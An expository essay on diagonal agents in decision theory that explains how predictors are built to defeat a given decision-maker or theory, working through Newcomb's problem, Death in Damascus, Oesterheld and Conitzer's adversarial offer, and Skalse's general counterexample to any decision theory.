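# Diagonal agents in decision theory: how such cases are built and whether they are realistic tests

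## What a diagonal agent is

A diagonal agent is an opponent that works out what another agent will do, or what that agent concludes about the opponent, and then acts so that the choice goes badly or the conclusion is false. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the outcome depends partly on things outside its control, which can include another agent's prediction of what it will choose. Decision theorists use diagonal agents to build problems that a given decision-maker, or anyone who follows a given theory of rational choice, must do badly on.

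The smallest case needs two agents and a fork in a path. One agent, the guesser, predicts which path the other, the walker, will take, writes down "left" or "right" and hides the paper. The walker knows how the guesser thinks, repeats the same reasoning to work out the guess, and takes the other path. Let G be the guess and W the walker's choice. The walker's rule is W = not-G, and the guess is correct only if G = W, so a correct guess would have to satisfy G = not-G, which neither "left" nor "right" does.

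Philosophers have known this figure since the 1960s. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, called such a chooser "contrapredictive" and made the motive exact: the chooser values surprising the predictor more than the whole gap between the best and the worst of the options, so that even a switch from the best to the worst is worth making if it proves the predictor wrong. The natural reply is that a guesser who knows all this should simply reverse the guess. Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, answer that the number of reversals makes no difference, because the opponent duplicates whichever prediction comes out last. (They reject Scriven's larger conclusion on other grounds, doubting that both parties could finish their calculations.)

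An agent is diagonal only in relation to a particular target. A bystander who reads the paper can predict which way the walker will go, as long as the walker is not also trying to defeat the bystander's prediction. Scriven notes that a chooser with n options can defeat at most n − 1 predictors, since n predictors could together name every option.

A very simple machine can defy predictions as the walker does. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red and a green light. It flashes red when given the prediction "green" and green when given the prediction "red". Such a box is easy to build, and it needs neither free will nor a break in the laws of physics. Its task is easier than the walker's because someone gives it the prediction, while the walker has to compute the prediction in time to act on it.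 Much of the later argument about whether diagonal agents can exist depends on that difference.

### Where the name comes from

The word "diagonal" comes from Georg Cantor's 1891 proof that no numbered list can contain every endless sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such list, we can build a missing sequence by going down the diagonal, reading the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on, and swapping every digit. If the list begins 0000…, 1111…, 0101…, 1010…, the diagonal reads 0, 1, 0, 0 and the new sequence begins 1011…. The new sequence is not on the list because it differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on.

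Alan Turing's halting problem has the same structure. The problem is whether one program, a universal predictor, could correctly predict for every program whether it will halt or run for ever. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov (2012) imagines an agent, itself a program, that begins by simulating the universal predictor to see what it predicts about the agent. The agent runs for ever if the prediction is that it will halt, and halts if the prediction is that it will run for ever. The predictor is therefore wrong about this agent, so there is no universal predictor. Nesov calls this check-and-contradict routine the "diagonal step".

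The result rules out a single predictor that is right about every program, but many programs can still be proved to halt. The trick also works against predictors that do exist. According to Nesov, an agent can make itself immune to an ordinary predictor if it knows the predictor well enough to simulate it and has the computing power to finish the simulation.

The swapped digits, the contrary program and the walker all involve a response that never agrees with its input. In mathematical terms, the response is a function with no fixed point, meaning no value that it sends to itself. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, which builds on work by the mathematician William Lawvere, derives both Cantor's theorem and the halting problem from one scheme that rests on a function of this kind. A diagonal case breaks down if the response has a fixed point.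 Suppose that the walker may also stand still, and does so whenever the guesser predicts it. Standing still is then a fixed point, and the guesser can be right by writing "stands still".

### Three meanings of "diagonalise"

People use "diagonalize" to mean at least three things. The simplest is to make a prediction false, as the light box does when someone feeds a prediction into it.

A diagonal agent can also prevent anyone from reaching a prediction at all. The guesser might be a careful logician who writes down only what she can prove, using rules that never prove a falsehood. If she could prove that the walker goes left, he would find the same proof and go right, so her rules would have proved a falsehood. There is therefore no such proof, and by the same reasoning there is no proof that he goes right. She writes nothing, and the walker picks a path on ordinary grounds. In the 2012 post,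 Nesov notes that predictions of this sort need not become wrong, but "they cease to be possible". Scriven had seen the difference too. He observed that an ordinary prediction is still a prediction when the predictor keeps it secret from its subject; here there is no prediction to keep secret. His theorem concludes that the predictor's information implies either a wrong prediction or none.

In its broadest use, the term means exploiting a weaker agent. *Diagonalization* (Habryka 2025), a LessWrong post of 16 November that year, tries to explain when paranoia makes sense. Its extreme case is an adversary who can easily predict everything you will do, including how you will react to being predicted. Such an adversary can treat you as part of the environment and search for the action that works out best for the adversary, given how you will react. Habryka called this diagonalising against the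 weaker agent. Diagonalising in this sense does not require any prediction to fail. A poker player who knows that her opponent folds to every large bet will take his money whether or not he has formed a view about her.

Habryka had picked up the word in circles around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose staff have written much on decision theory. He said he was unsure whether he used it as they did, and the earliest use he could find was Nesov's post. His first version also claimed that if one agent can predict another, the other cannot predict it back, because that would lead to an infinite regress. In the comments under *Diagonalization*, Nesov objected that this holds only if one of the two acts contrary to the other's prediction. Otherwise, agents can reason about each other and about each other's reasoning. He compared them to a Python program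 that prints a Java program that in turn prints the Python program, where neither is the "bigger" one.

Habryka accepted the point and rewrote the passage around rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that each player predicts the other perfectly and plays the winning reply. If B is going to play rock, A plays paper. But B foresees the paper and plays scissors, which contradicts the assumption that B was going to play rock. The revised argument shows only that two players cannot both predict perfectly and both counter what they predict. It also applies only to players who do not pick at random, since rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium in which each player chooses each move a third of the time.

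Nesov and Habryka did not quite agree on the word itself. Nesov held that to diagonalise is to stop a prediction from being made, or to leave a probabilistic predictor no more confident than it was at the start. In his view, merely making a prediction come out wrong by acting against it does not count. (The prediction in his own halting story does come out wrong, but only because a universal predictor has to answer and so can fail in no other way.) Habryka granted that "diagonalization" suits this narrow meaning and said he wanted a name for the broader practice of simulating other agents to get around their predictions. Nesov replied that the simulating is not the hostile part, because agents who want to cooperate may also need to simulate each other. Habryka mentioned the poker term "leveling", and a commenter suggested "yomi", a Japanese word for reading an opponent that players of fighting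 games already use, but neither has replaced "diagonalise".

The loose definition of a diagonal agent that opens this section covers all these uses, but they require different evidence. In the constructed cases below, "diagonalise" means making a conclusion false or penalising a predicted choice. Nesov's narrow meaning applies to decision-makers that guard against predictions of themselves. Habryka's meaning applies to real opponents, where the practical question is how well one party can model the other.

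### Newcomb's problem and the theories at stake

Most diagonal problems in decision theory are variants of Newcomb's problem, which is named after the physicist William Newcomb and which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A decision-maker faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before she chooses, a predictor forecasts her choice, putting $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast is one-boxing and leaving it empty otherwise. Nothing can change the contents after that. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which 99% of the predictor's past forecasts in such cases were correct.

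| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. Taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, which is always $1,000 more. So the agent takes both boxes and, since the predictor usually predicts this, usually leaves with $1,000.

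An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The agent takes one box, because learning that it had done so would mean a 99% chance that the box contained the million, for an expected $990,000. Learning that it had taken both would mean only a 1% chance of the million and an expected $11,000.

Logical decision theories also recommend taking one box, but for a different reason. They treat the decision as the output of a procedure, which the predictor has in effect also run by modelling the decision-maker. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the decision-maker and predictor to calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out the same sum. If both calculators work properly, it makes no sense to imagine them giving different answers. The decision-maker therefore considers only the worlds in which choice and prediction match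 (errors aside), and picks the better one.

The family has three main members. Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, has the agent choose as if it were determining the result of the abstract computation it carries out. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has the agent choose a plan for what to do under each possible observation, judging the plan from the standpoint it had before observing anything. In functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, the agent asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?"

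A case about smoking separates EDT from this family, which Newcomb's problem alone does not do. In this case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. A standard EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, and so does an FDT agent, since the lesion contains no model of anyone's decision procedure.

Much of the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) says that the two-boxer assumes the prediction is fixed, so a different choice would have made it wrong, while the one-boxer assumes the predictor would have foreseen the different choice too. On this account, both reason correctly from their assumptions.

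In a version of Newcomb's problem, a diagonal agent puts the money wherever the decision-maker, or a follower of her theory, will not look for it. Newcomb's own predictor only tries to predict correctly, and a decision-maker who predictably takes one box becomes rich. Defenders of CDT have long denied that losing in such problems shows a theory to be wrong, arguing that Newcomb's problem itself rewards irrationality. Wolfgang Schwarz, reviewing the FDT paper, considers a version in which both boxes are transparent and maintains that taking both is rational, although nearly everyone who takes only one ends up a millionaire. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that defence for Newcomb's problem, but they concede that one can always devise a problem that rewards a bad theory. Their example is a predictor who pays only those who choose the alphabetically first act because their theory tells them to.

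*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) goes further and gives a method for building, for any decision theory, a case in which that theory loses. If the method works, such a loss cannot by itself refute a theory, because every theory would then be refuted. Yet critics of CDT count its losses to predictors against it, and some of those losses seem to reveal real defects. This leaves open when a loss to a diagonal agent counts against a decision theory.

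## How to build an opponent that acts against your reasoning about it

The walker's method at the fork generalises to any decision-maker and any set of moves:

```
opponent(decision_maker, situation):
    choice = predict(decision_maker, situation)
    for each move m open to the opponent:
        payoff[m] = what she gets if she makes that choice and the opponent plays m
    play the move with the lowest payoff
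```

The prediction can come from a full simulation, a proof about the decision-maker's program or a statistical guess from her past behaviour. The lines after the prediction are the diagonal step, and they are easy. The hard part is predicting a decision-maker who knows the opponent's rule and reasons about it, since a good model of her has to include her thoughts about the opponent. The cases below stipulate that the prediction succeeds, either always or with some stated accuracy, and assume that the opponent models the person who will actually choose. An opponent that models a typical follower of her decision theory poses a different problem, because she may be able to work out what that follower does and do something else.

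### The guessing game

Suppose the guesser at the fork wins $100 if she writes down the path the walker takes, and nothing otherwise. She has no coin or other source of randomness that he can't predict, so her guess is the output of some fixed procedure. He can run the same procedure and take the other path, so she loses however clever her procedure is.

Her beliefs about him will also be false, as long as she guesses what she believes. If she believes that he will go left, she writes "left" and he goes right. Believing that he will go right fails in the same way. She could have a true belief by writing "left" while believing that he will go right, but she would still lose the $100. A walker who modelled her beliefs instead of her guesses would make her belief false even then.

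She might instead say that he is equally likely to go either way. If she varies her guesses from game to game, this can be well calibrated, since he will go left about half the time, but her chance of winning is still zero. The probability that he goes left differs from the probability that he goes left given that she has written "left", and the dispute between the decision theories is largely about which probability should guide her.

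The guesser can still know for certain that if she guesses left, he goes right, and if she guesses right, he goes left. Both follow from the walker's rule, so she can establish them before she has any idea what she will guess. In the comments under his 2012 post, Nesov remarked that a diagonal rule can make an event unpredictable while leaving it "conditionally predictable", meaning predictable once we assume what the agent itself decides. He suggested that this combination might be what it means to gain control over an event. By that standard, the guesser controls the walker completely. If she knows that the bridge on the left-hand path is down and wants to save him, she writes "left" and he goes right. She cannot use this control to win the game, because winning requires her guess to match his choice.

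### An opponent that has already moved

A diagonal agent can also act before the decision-maker does, as long as it hides its move. The timing matters a good deal to decision theorists. If the walker read her guess and then went the other way, her guess would cause his move, and every theory would tell her to take that into account. If an opponent acted yesterday, based on a prediction, her choice is still correlated with its move but does not cause it.

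Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give formulas that show how the theories part company here. Let a be an act, m the opponent's hidden move, and u(a, m) what the decision-maker gets if she does a and the opponent has played m. Adapted to this setting, the formulas are:

```
EDT:  value(a) = Σ P(m | a) × u(a, m)
CDT:  value(a) = Σ P(m | do(act = a)) × u(a, m)
FDT:  value(a) = Σ P(m | do(procedure outputs a)) × u(a, m)
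```

EDT, CDT and FDT all average the payoff over the opponent's possible moves, but they use different probabilities. EDT uses the probability of m given that she does a. The "do" in the CDT and FDT formulas marks an imagined intervention, which sets one variable and changes only what depends on it. CDT intervenes on the physical act. Since the act has no effect on a move that the opponent made yesterday, the probability of m stays the same whatever she does. FDT intervenes on the output of her decision procedure, and the opponent's prediction changes with it.

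Nesov's "Problem 3" is one of the simplest cases of this kind. A predictor presents two boxes and says that it has just simulated the decision-maker in this same situation and put $100 in the box the simulation did not choose.

An EDT agent reasons that if she takes box 1, the simulation also took box 1 and the money is in box 2. Box 1 is therefore worth nothing to her, and by the same reasoning so is box 2. An FDT agent supposes that her procedure outputs "box 1", notes that it must have done so in the simulation as well, and also values each box at nothing, so both agents are indifferent between the boxes. A CDT agent starts from her probability p that the money is in box 1, which makes box 1 worth $100 × p and box 2 worth $100 × (1 − p). At least one box, say box 1, is then worth $50 or more. Once she notices that she is inclined to take box 1, she has evidence that the simulation was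 inclined the same way and that the money is in box 2. She lowers p and box 2 now looks better, but her new inclination to take box 2 is evidence that the money is in box 1.

Everyone leaves with nothing. Nesov observed that the set-up penalizes whatever an agent chooses, regardless of the algorithm it uses to choose, and that the agent can avoid this by becoming unpredictable, for instance by tossing a coin. The CDT agent's hope of $50 is false, but she loses nothing by it here because she had no better option.

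### Death in Damascus

Adding a small price to one of the options is enough to make the illusion cost the agent money. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced Death in Damascus in 1978, and Soares and Levinstein use a version with such a price. A traveller in Damascus meets Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Yesterday, Death predicted which city she would choose and chose the same one. He predicts perfectly and cannot change his choice. She dies if they are in the same city and otherwise survives, which she values at $1,000.

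| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flees | $999 | −$1 |

Because Death is never wrong, the only possible outcomes are the $0 and the −$1. An EDT agent compares just these two. Given that she stays, Death is in Damascus and she gets $0, and given that she flees, he is in Aleppo and she gets −$1, so she stays. An FDT agent also stays, because she reasons that if her procedure were to output "flee", Death would have foreseen it and gone to Aleppo, and she would be dead and a dollar poorer.

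Suppose a CDT agent assigns probability s to Death being in Damascus. For her, staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − s) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × s − $1. If she starts out 90% confident that she will stay, s is also 0.9, because Death predicts perfectly. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899, so she should flee. But if she becomes sure that she will flee, s falls to zero. Fleeing is then worth −$1 and staying $1,000, so she should stay. Whichever act she settles on, the other looks better. In an exchange with an anonymous correspondent that MIRI published, Soares says that a machine built to follow the CDT equation exactly would either crash on this problem or loop forever.

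The causal theorists James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius have each replied that the traveller stops too early if she acts on her first calculation, because the calculation is itself evidence. She regards herself as someone who does what has the best expected effects. When she learns that fleeing looks better, she should therefore become more confident that she will flee, and so more confident that Death is in Aleppo. She then calculates again. If she keeps moving her confidence towards whichever option looks better, without ever jumping to certainty, she ends up where the two options look equally good. If s is her probability of staying, this happens when $1,000 × (1 − s) = $1,000 × s − $1, which gives s = 0.5005, or a 50.05% chance that she will stay.

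It is less clear what she should then do. According to Soares and Levinstein, Joyce permits her to choose either option or let a coin of any bias decide, while Arntzenius thinks the theory ultimately settles only what she should believe. Soares and Levinstein assume that she tosses a mental coin, weighted to match her beliefs. The coin seems random to her, but Death can foresee how it lands. So she always dies, and nearly half the time she has also paid a dollar for the trip. At the resting point she values each option at $499.50, although she knows she will get either $0 or −$1.

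The correspondent in the MIRI exchange thought the problem itself was at fault. Game theorists normally assume that a rational agent has correct beliefs, including about what she herself will do, and chooses the best response to them. A CDT agent who faces Death cannot do both. If she correctly believes that she will stay, staying is not her best response. On this view, the story breaks the usual assumptions about rational agents regardless of what CDT recommends. Soares answered that the conflict arises only if "best response" means best by CDT's standard. An FDT agent expects to stay, and staying is the best response by her standard, so she satisfies both assumptions.

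He granted the correspondent's point that any sensible person would notice that Death will find her in either city, and would at least keep the dollar. But CDT does not let her act on this, because even if she knows she cannot escape, the formula has her evaluate each city as if Death's location were independent of her decision. That seems right as a description of the formula. It is less clear that it is a serious objection, since the traveller's main misfortune is having met Death, and CDT adds a loss of about fifty cents on average.

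Soares and Levinstein raise the amount with a variant called Death on Olympus. Fleeing to Aleppo is now free, and a third option is to pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Anyone who dies there gets to talk with the gods, which the traveller values at $1,501. After the fee, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
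|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

EDT and FDT agents climb Olympus, where Death meets them, and get $500. For a CDT agent, either city pays more than Olympus wherever Death is, so further deliberation can't make her prefer the climb. She goes to one of the cities and gets $0.

This is a bigger loss, but the argument is familiar to committed causal theorists. Olympus is worse than the alternatives whatever Death has done, just as taking one box is worse than taking two whatever Newcomb's predictor has done. A causal theorist who accepts that one-boxers will get rich in Newcomb's problem can accept this loss too, because the CDT agent has lost only by comparison with agents who follow other theories.

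### The adversarial offer

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) set out to find a case that compares the agent's choice with doing nothing. In their adversarial offer, a seller presents two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not take. Both believe his prediction is accurate with probability 0.75, and she cannot randomize in a way that he is unable to predict.

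| The seller predicted that she would | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | empty | $3 |
| Buy box 2 | $3 | empty |
| Buy nothing | $3 | $3 |

An EDT agent evaluates each option conditional on her choosing it. If she buys box 1, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted this and left the box empty, and a 25% chance that it contains $3. Her expected gain is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and it is the same for box 2. Buying neither box gets her $0, so she declines.

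Let p1, p2 and p0 be a CDT agent's probabilities that the seller predicted she would buy box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 contains money if he predicted box 2 or no purchase, which has probability p2 + p0. Box 2 contains money with probability p1 + p0. These probabilities add up to 1 + p0, so at least one box has a 50% chance or better of containing $3. The expected value of that box is at least $1.50 and it costs $1, so she expects to gain at least $0.50 and buys it.

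After buying the box, she treats her purchase as evidence about its contents and now thinks it is empty with probability 0.75. She has paid a dollar for something worth 75 cents. Over many such sales, buyers lose $0.25 each on average and the seller gains the same amount. This loss is compatible with the $0.50 gain, because the two figures come from different probabilities. She expects to gain $0.50 if she ignores what her choice reveals about the seller's prediction, and to lose $0.25 if she takes it into account.

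Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller can profit with any accuracy above one half, not just 75%, if he adjusts the prize. With an accuracy of ½ + ε, he puts between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the box he expects her to leave. If he is right 55% of the time, the upper limit is about $2.22. Suppose he uses $2.10. The CDT agent still values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, and the seller makes $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or five and a half cents, on average per sale.

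An FDT agent declines the offer as long as the seller's accuracy comes from modelling how she decides. If her procedure output "box 1", his model of it would probably have done so too, so she calculates the same value for buying as the EDT agent, −$0.25. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that, as they understand them, the theories that recommend one-boxing all recommend declining. FDT's verdict might be different if the seller relied only on a correlation, for instance if he had noticed that left-handed people tend to buy the box on the left. FDT ignores the correlation in the smoking case, and it would seem to ignore this one for the same reason. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that there is no full theory yet of when one procedure is similar enough to another.

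Declining is also awkward, because if the seller correctly predicts that an EDT agent will refuse, he fills both boxes. When she walks away, there is probably $6 in front of her, and she could have bought $3 of it for $1. To a causal theorist this looks like irrational restraint. Her defender will answer that the seller would not have put the money there for a buyer disposed to take it. This is the familiar disagreement from Newcomb's problem, except that here the causal theorist can't say she made the best of a bad situation, since she could have kept her dollar. The seller also profits from CDT agents and so has a reason to look for them, whereas Newcomb's predictor gives money away for no obvious reason.

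### Paying to avoid the offer

So far the buyer loses only on average, and the parties to this debate disagree about which averages matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a second stage that makes the loss certain. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and his offer on Tuesday. On Monday he tells the buyer that he will cancel Tuesday's offer if she pays him $0.20. He has not tried to predict whether she will pay, and she cannot commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

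A CDT agent pays on Monday, although it seems that nobody should, because refusing on both days costs nothing. She treats Tuesday's choice like any other future event. She knows that she will buy a box and that people who buy one lose $0.25 on average, so paying $0.20 to avoid that expected loss is a good deal. She is then certain to be worse off than if she had refused both times. Philosophers call a series of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

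The order of the stages matters. If the seller instead sold her a box first and then charged a small fee to take it back, a buyer who knows the rules would foresee returning the box and might not buy it. An EDT agent who knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the $0.20, and would be sensible to do so, so the buyer's reasoning on Monday is not at fault.

A bookmaker in a proper Dutch book should not know more than the bettor, and some will object that the seller knows more than the buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer this by having a third party make the prediction and fill the boxes. The seller never looks inside, so he knows as much about the contents as the buyer does.

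A better defence is that CDT gives different advice at different times in other cases too, and that this can be reasonable. Before Newcomb's predictor has examined her, a CDT agent would pay to bind herself to taking one box, but afterwards she takes two. She can explain the change by pointing to the prediction, because until then her commitment could affect what went into the box. An EDT agent's preference changes in a similar way when both boxes are transparent, and she can point to the moment she saw the contents. The two-stage offer has no such moment, because the seller made his prediction on Sunday, before either of her decisions, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The only change is that Tuesday's choice has become her present one, and CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

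### Testing the causal theorists' replies on the offer

Applying Joyce's and Arntzenius's method to the adversarial offer makes the buyer's beliefs stable but doesn't save her any money. Whatever she believes, some box looks at least $0.50 better than buying nothing, so she grows more confident that she will buy as she deliberates. If she leans towards box 1, box 2 starts to look better, and the reverse. She ends up thinking that she is equally likely to buy either one, and both still look at least $0.50 better than buying nothing. She then picks one by a mental coin toss that the seller can foresee three times out of four, and loses $0.25 on average. In Damascus the same method left her worse off by no more than the dollar fare, but here it leads her away from buying nothing, which is the only free option.

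Another reply appeals to ratifiability. An option is ratifiable if CDT would still recommend it to someone who was already sure she was going to choose it. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable and taking one is not, and some causal theorists say a rational agent should choose only ratifiable options. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the adversarial offer has no ratifiable option. A buyer who is sure she will take box 1 thinks there is probably $3 in box 2 and would rather take that, and the same holds with the boxes reversed. If she is sure she will decline, she thinks both boxes are probably full and would rather buy one. A ratificationist can say she should toss a coin whose outcome the seller cannot foresee, but the case stipulates that she doesn't have one.

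A defender of CDT could also have the buyer evaluate whole plans, so that on Tuesday she does what she would have committed to on Monday. There are four plans: pay the $0.20, buy box 1, buy box 2, or refuse everything. Refusing everything is always $0.20 better than paying, so she never pays to cancel. This removes the certain loss but not the expected loss. Even on Monday, the seller's prediction is a day old and she cannot affect it, so buying one of the boxes still looks better to her than refusing everything. In the original offer, there is only one decision, so choosing a plan is the same as choosing an act, and she buys a box as before.

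Planning can also make the answer to Newcomb's problem depend on an unrelated earlier decision. Suppose that on Thursday someone decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor examines her, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. If she must follow the plan she would have committed to at her first decision, she should take one box, because on Thursday the prediction had not yet been made. If she had no decision to make on Thursday, she should take two. Few causal theorists will want their answer to depend on this. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that it is unclear what a planner should do if her spouse, who shares her bank account, her beliefs and her decision theory, is the one who answers the seller on Monday.

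The most promising repair they discuss changes the buyer's probabilities but not her view of causation. The argument that some box must be worth $1.50 assumed that she has one definite probability for each of the seller's predictions, and she may have no good basis for one against an opponent like this. Suppose instead that she considers several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is, and judges each option by the distribution on which it does worst. If those two distributions put the chance of an empty box at 75%, buying either box has a worst-case expected value of −$0.25 or lower. Declining is worth $0 on every distribution, so she declines. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is $1,000 better on every distribution.

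This means giving up the plausible-sounding principle that an agent should always accept at least one of two complementary bets, as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would. The two boxes are roughly such a pair, since whenever one is empty the other is full. The philosopher Seamus Bradley has argued that agents with imprecise probabilities should not follow this principle in general, though he was considering other kinds of Dutch book.

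The cautious rule also handles Death in Damascus, if the traveller takes seriously both the possibility that Death is certainly in Damascus and the possibility that he is certainly in Aleppo. Her worst result is $0 if she stays and −$1 if she flees, so she stays and keeps her dollar. The rule does not lead her to go up Mount Olympus, because the worst result there is −$1, against $0 in either city. She ends up with nothing, while the EDT and FDT agents collect their $500. A causal theorist who adopts the rule can stop paying her opponents in these cases, but she still has to turn down any gain that depends on choosing a dominated option.

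## How to build a problem against a whole decision theory

The opponents in the last section modelled the person about to choose, so anyone they could predict was liable to lose. A problem-setter can also target a decision theory, here called XDT, by working out what a follower of XDT would choose and arranging the payoffs so that this choice does badly. The setter does not model the person who then has to choose. If she follows XDT, she gets less money than a follower of another theory would have got from the same boxes.

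Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some problems reward bad theories, but they hope for a theory that matches or beats every rival in fair problems. Informally, they call a problem fair if the decision-maker's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Joar Skalse argues that no theory can match or beat every rival even in fair problems.

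### Skalse's two boxes

A transparent box holds $1,000 and stands next to an opaque one. The decision-maker may take either box but not both. The setter fills the opaque box by a rule that she knows:

```
if XDT permits taking the opaque box in this problem:
    opaque box = $0
else:
    opaque box = $2,000
```

Skalse calls this problem DP(XDT). XDT might permit only one of the boxes, or it might permit either. For each case, Skalse describes a rival theory, YDT, whose followers do better than XDT's or at least run no risk of doing worse.

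| XDT permits | Opaque box holds | XDT's follower gets | YDT recommends | YDT's follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | Transparent | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | Transparent | $1,000 |

In the first two cases, YDT just reverses XDT's recommendation, and its follower ends up $1,000 ahead. The third case is closer. Skalse treats XDT's permission as a set of probabilities with which a follower may take the opaque box. Since that box is empty, a follower who takes it with probability p expects $1,000 × (1 − p), while YDT's follower is sure of $1,000. The XDT follower can draw level by always taking the transparent box, if XDT allows it, but XDT doesn't tell her to. (Skalse remarks that a follower who is certain to take the opaque box would find $2,000 in it. That is a slip, because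 under his own rule XDT's permission has emptied the box.)

Adding an instruction to XDT for this one problem helps only temporarily, because the result is a new theory, XDT+, and the setter can build a new problem, DP(XDT+), against it.

FDT is a sensible theory, but it does worse than CDT in DP(FDT), the problem built against it. An FDT agent reasons that if her procedure outputs "opaque", the setter, who consulted the same procedure, will have left the opaque box empty, and she will get nothing. If it outputs "transparent", she gets $1,000. She therefore takes the transparent box and leaves $2,000 in the opaque one. A CDT agent facing the same problem can follow this reasoning, infer that the opaque box is full, and take it.

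It is harder to say what CDT recommends in DP(CDT). If CDT permits only the transparent box, the opaque box holds $2,000 and looks better. If it permits the opaque box, that box is empty and the transparent one looks better. An agent who knows what CDT recommends is in much the same position as the traveller in Damascus. Skalse's proof doesn't show how CDT resolves this, but it assumes that every theory under discussion permits at least one option in every problem. Skalse notes that plain ratificationism fails this condition, though refined versions can meet it.

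The proof also assumes that the setter can compute what XDT permits. Skalse thinks this must be possible if a decision-maker can use XDT at all. Some theories' recommendations depend on the decision-maker's starting beliefs, and for those theories the setter specifies the beliefs as well as the theory. Skalse assumes for the sake of argument that DP(XDT) is a fair problem, then considers reasons to deny it.

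Given these assumptions, every theory has a problem in which following it does not guarantee doing as well as everyone else. This does not make YDT a better theory, because following YDT does not guarantee this in DP(YDT) either. YDT can even be a silly rule. In the second and third cases, it could be the rule of always taking the box you can see into.

Skalse points out that the boxes contain the same amounts whoever faces them, so causal theorists can't use their usual defence of two-boxing, that the predictor gave the two-boxer worse options to begin with. The setter can fill the boxes without knowing who will choose, so the objection that human choices are too hard to predict doesn't apply either.

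### Newcomb's boxes, filled for someone else

Nine years before Skalse's paper, a LessWrong user called drnickbone published a less general version of the argument in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012). In Problem 1, Omega, the customary name for a perfectly reliable predictor, presents the two boxes from Newcomb's problem. One is opaque, and the other holds $1,000. Omega announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only the opaque box, and nothing if the agent took both.

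A TDT agent reasons that her decision and the simulated agent's decision come from the same computation. She therefore expects $1,000 if she takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if she takes one, so she takes one. A CDT agent can work out that the simulated agent took one box and that the million is there, so she takes both and gets $1,001,000. The TDT agent's reasoning holds for any amount below $1,000,000 in the first box, so the gap can be much wider. If that box contains $900,000, the TDT agent still leaves with $1,000,000, while the CDT agent leaves with $1,900,000.

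Problem 1 works only against theories that recommend one-boxing. If Omega simulates a CDT agent, the simulated agent takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty, and nobody can get more than the $1,000 that a real CDT agent gets. The same post has a second problem, with ten boxes, that a commenter extended to any theory. Another commenter compared the result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Adding an unprovable sentence to a system of arithmetic as an axiom produces a new system with an unprovable sentence of its own, and patching a decision theory similarly produces a new theory that fails a problem of its own.

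Some commenters tried to avoid the problem by using small differences between programs. Suppose Alice and Bob are two TDT programs, identical except that each contains a comment giving its name, and Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice can't distinguish herself from the simulation, so she takes one box. Bob sees Alice's name in the simulated code, so he knows Omega didn't simulate him. He also knows that Alice takes one box, so he takes both and gets $1,001,000.

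This looks like cheating, because TDT agents are supposed to cooperate with programs that are essentially the same as themselves. If Bob treats Alice as a stranger here, he might do the same when they could both gain by cooperating. Bob's defender in the thread replied that the two situations differ. When Alice and Bob play each other, each faces a program that matches its own apart from a comment, so their positions are symmetrical and they should make the same choice. In Omega's problem, Bob and the simulated Alice both face a simulation of Alice, but only her code matches it exactly. Bob can therefore think of Alice as the same kind of agent facing a different problem.

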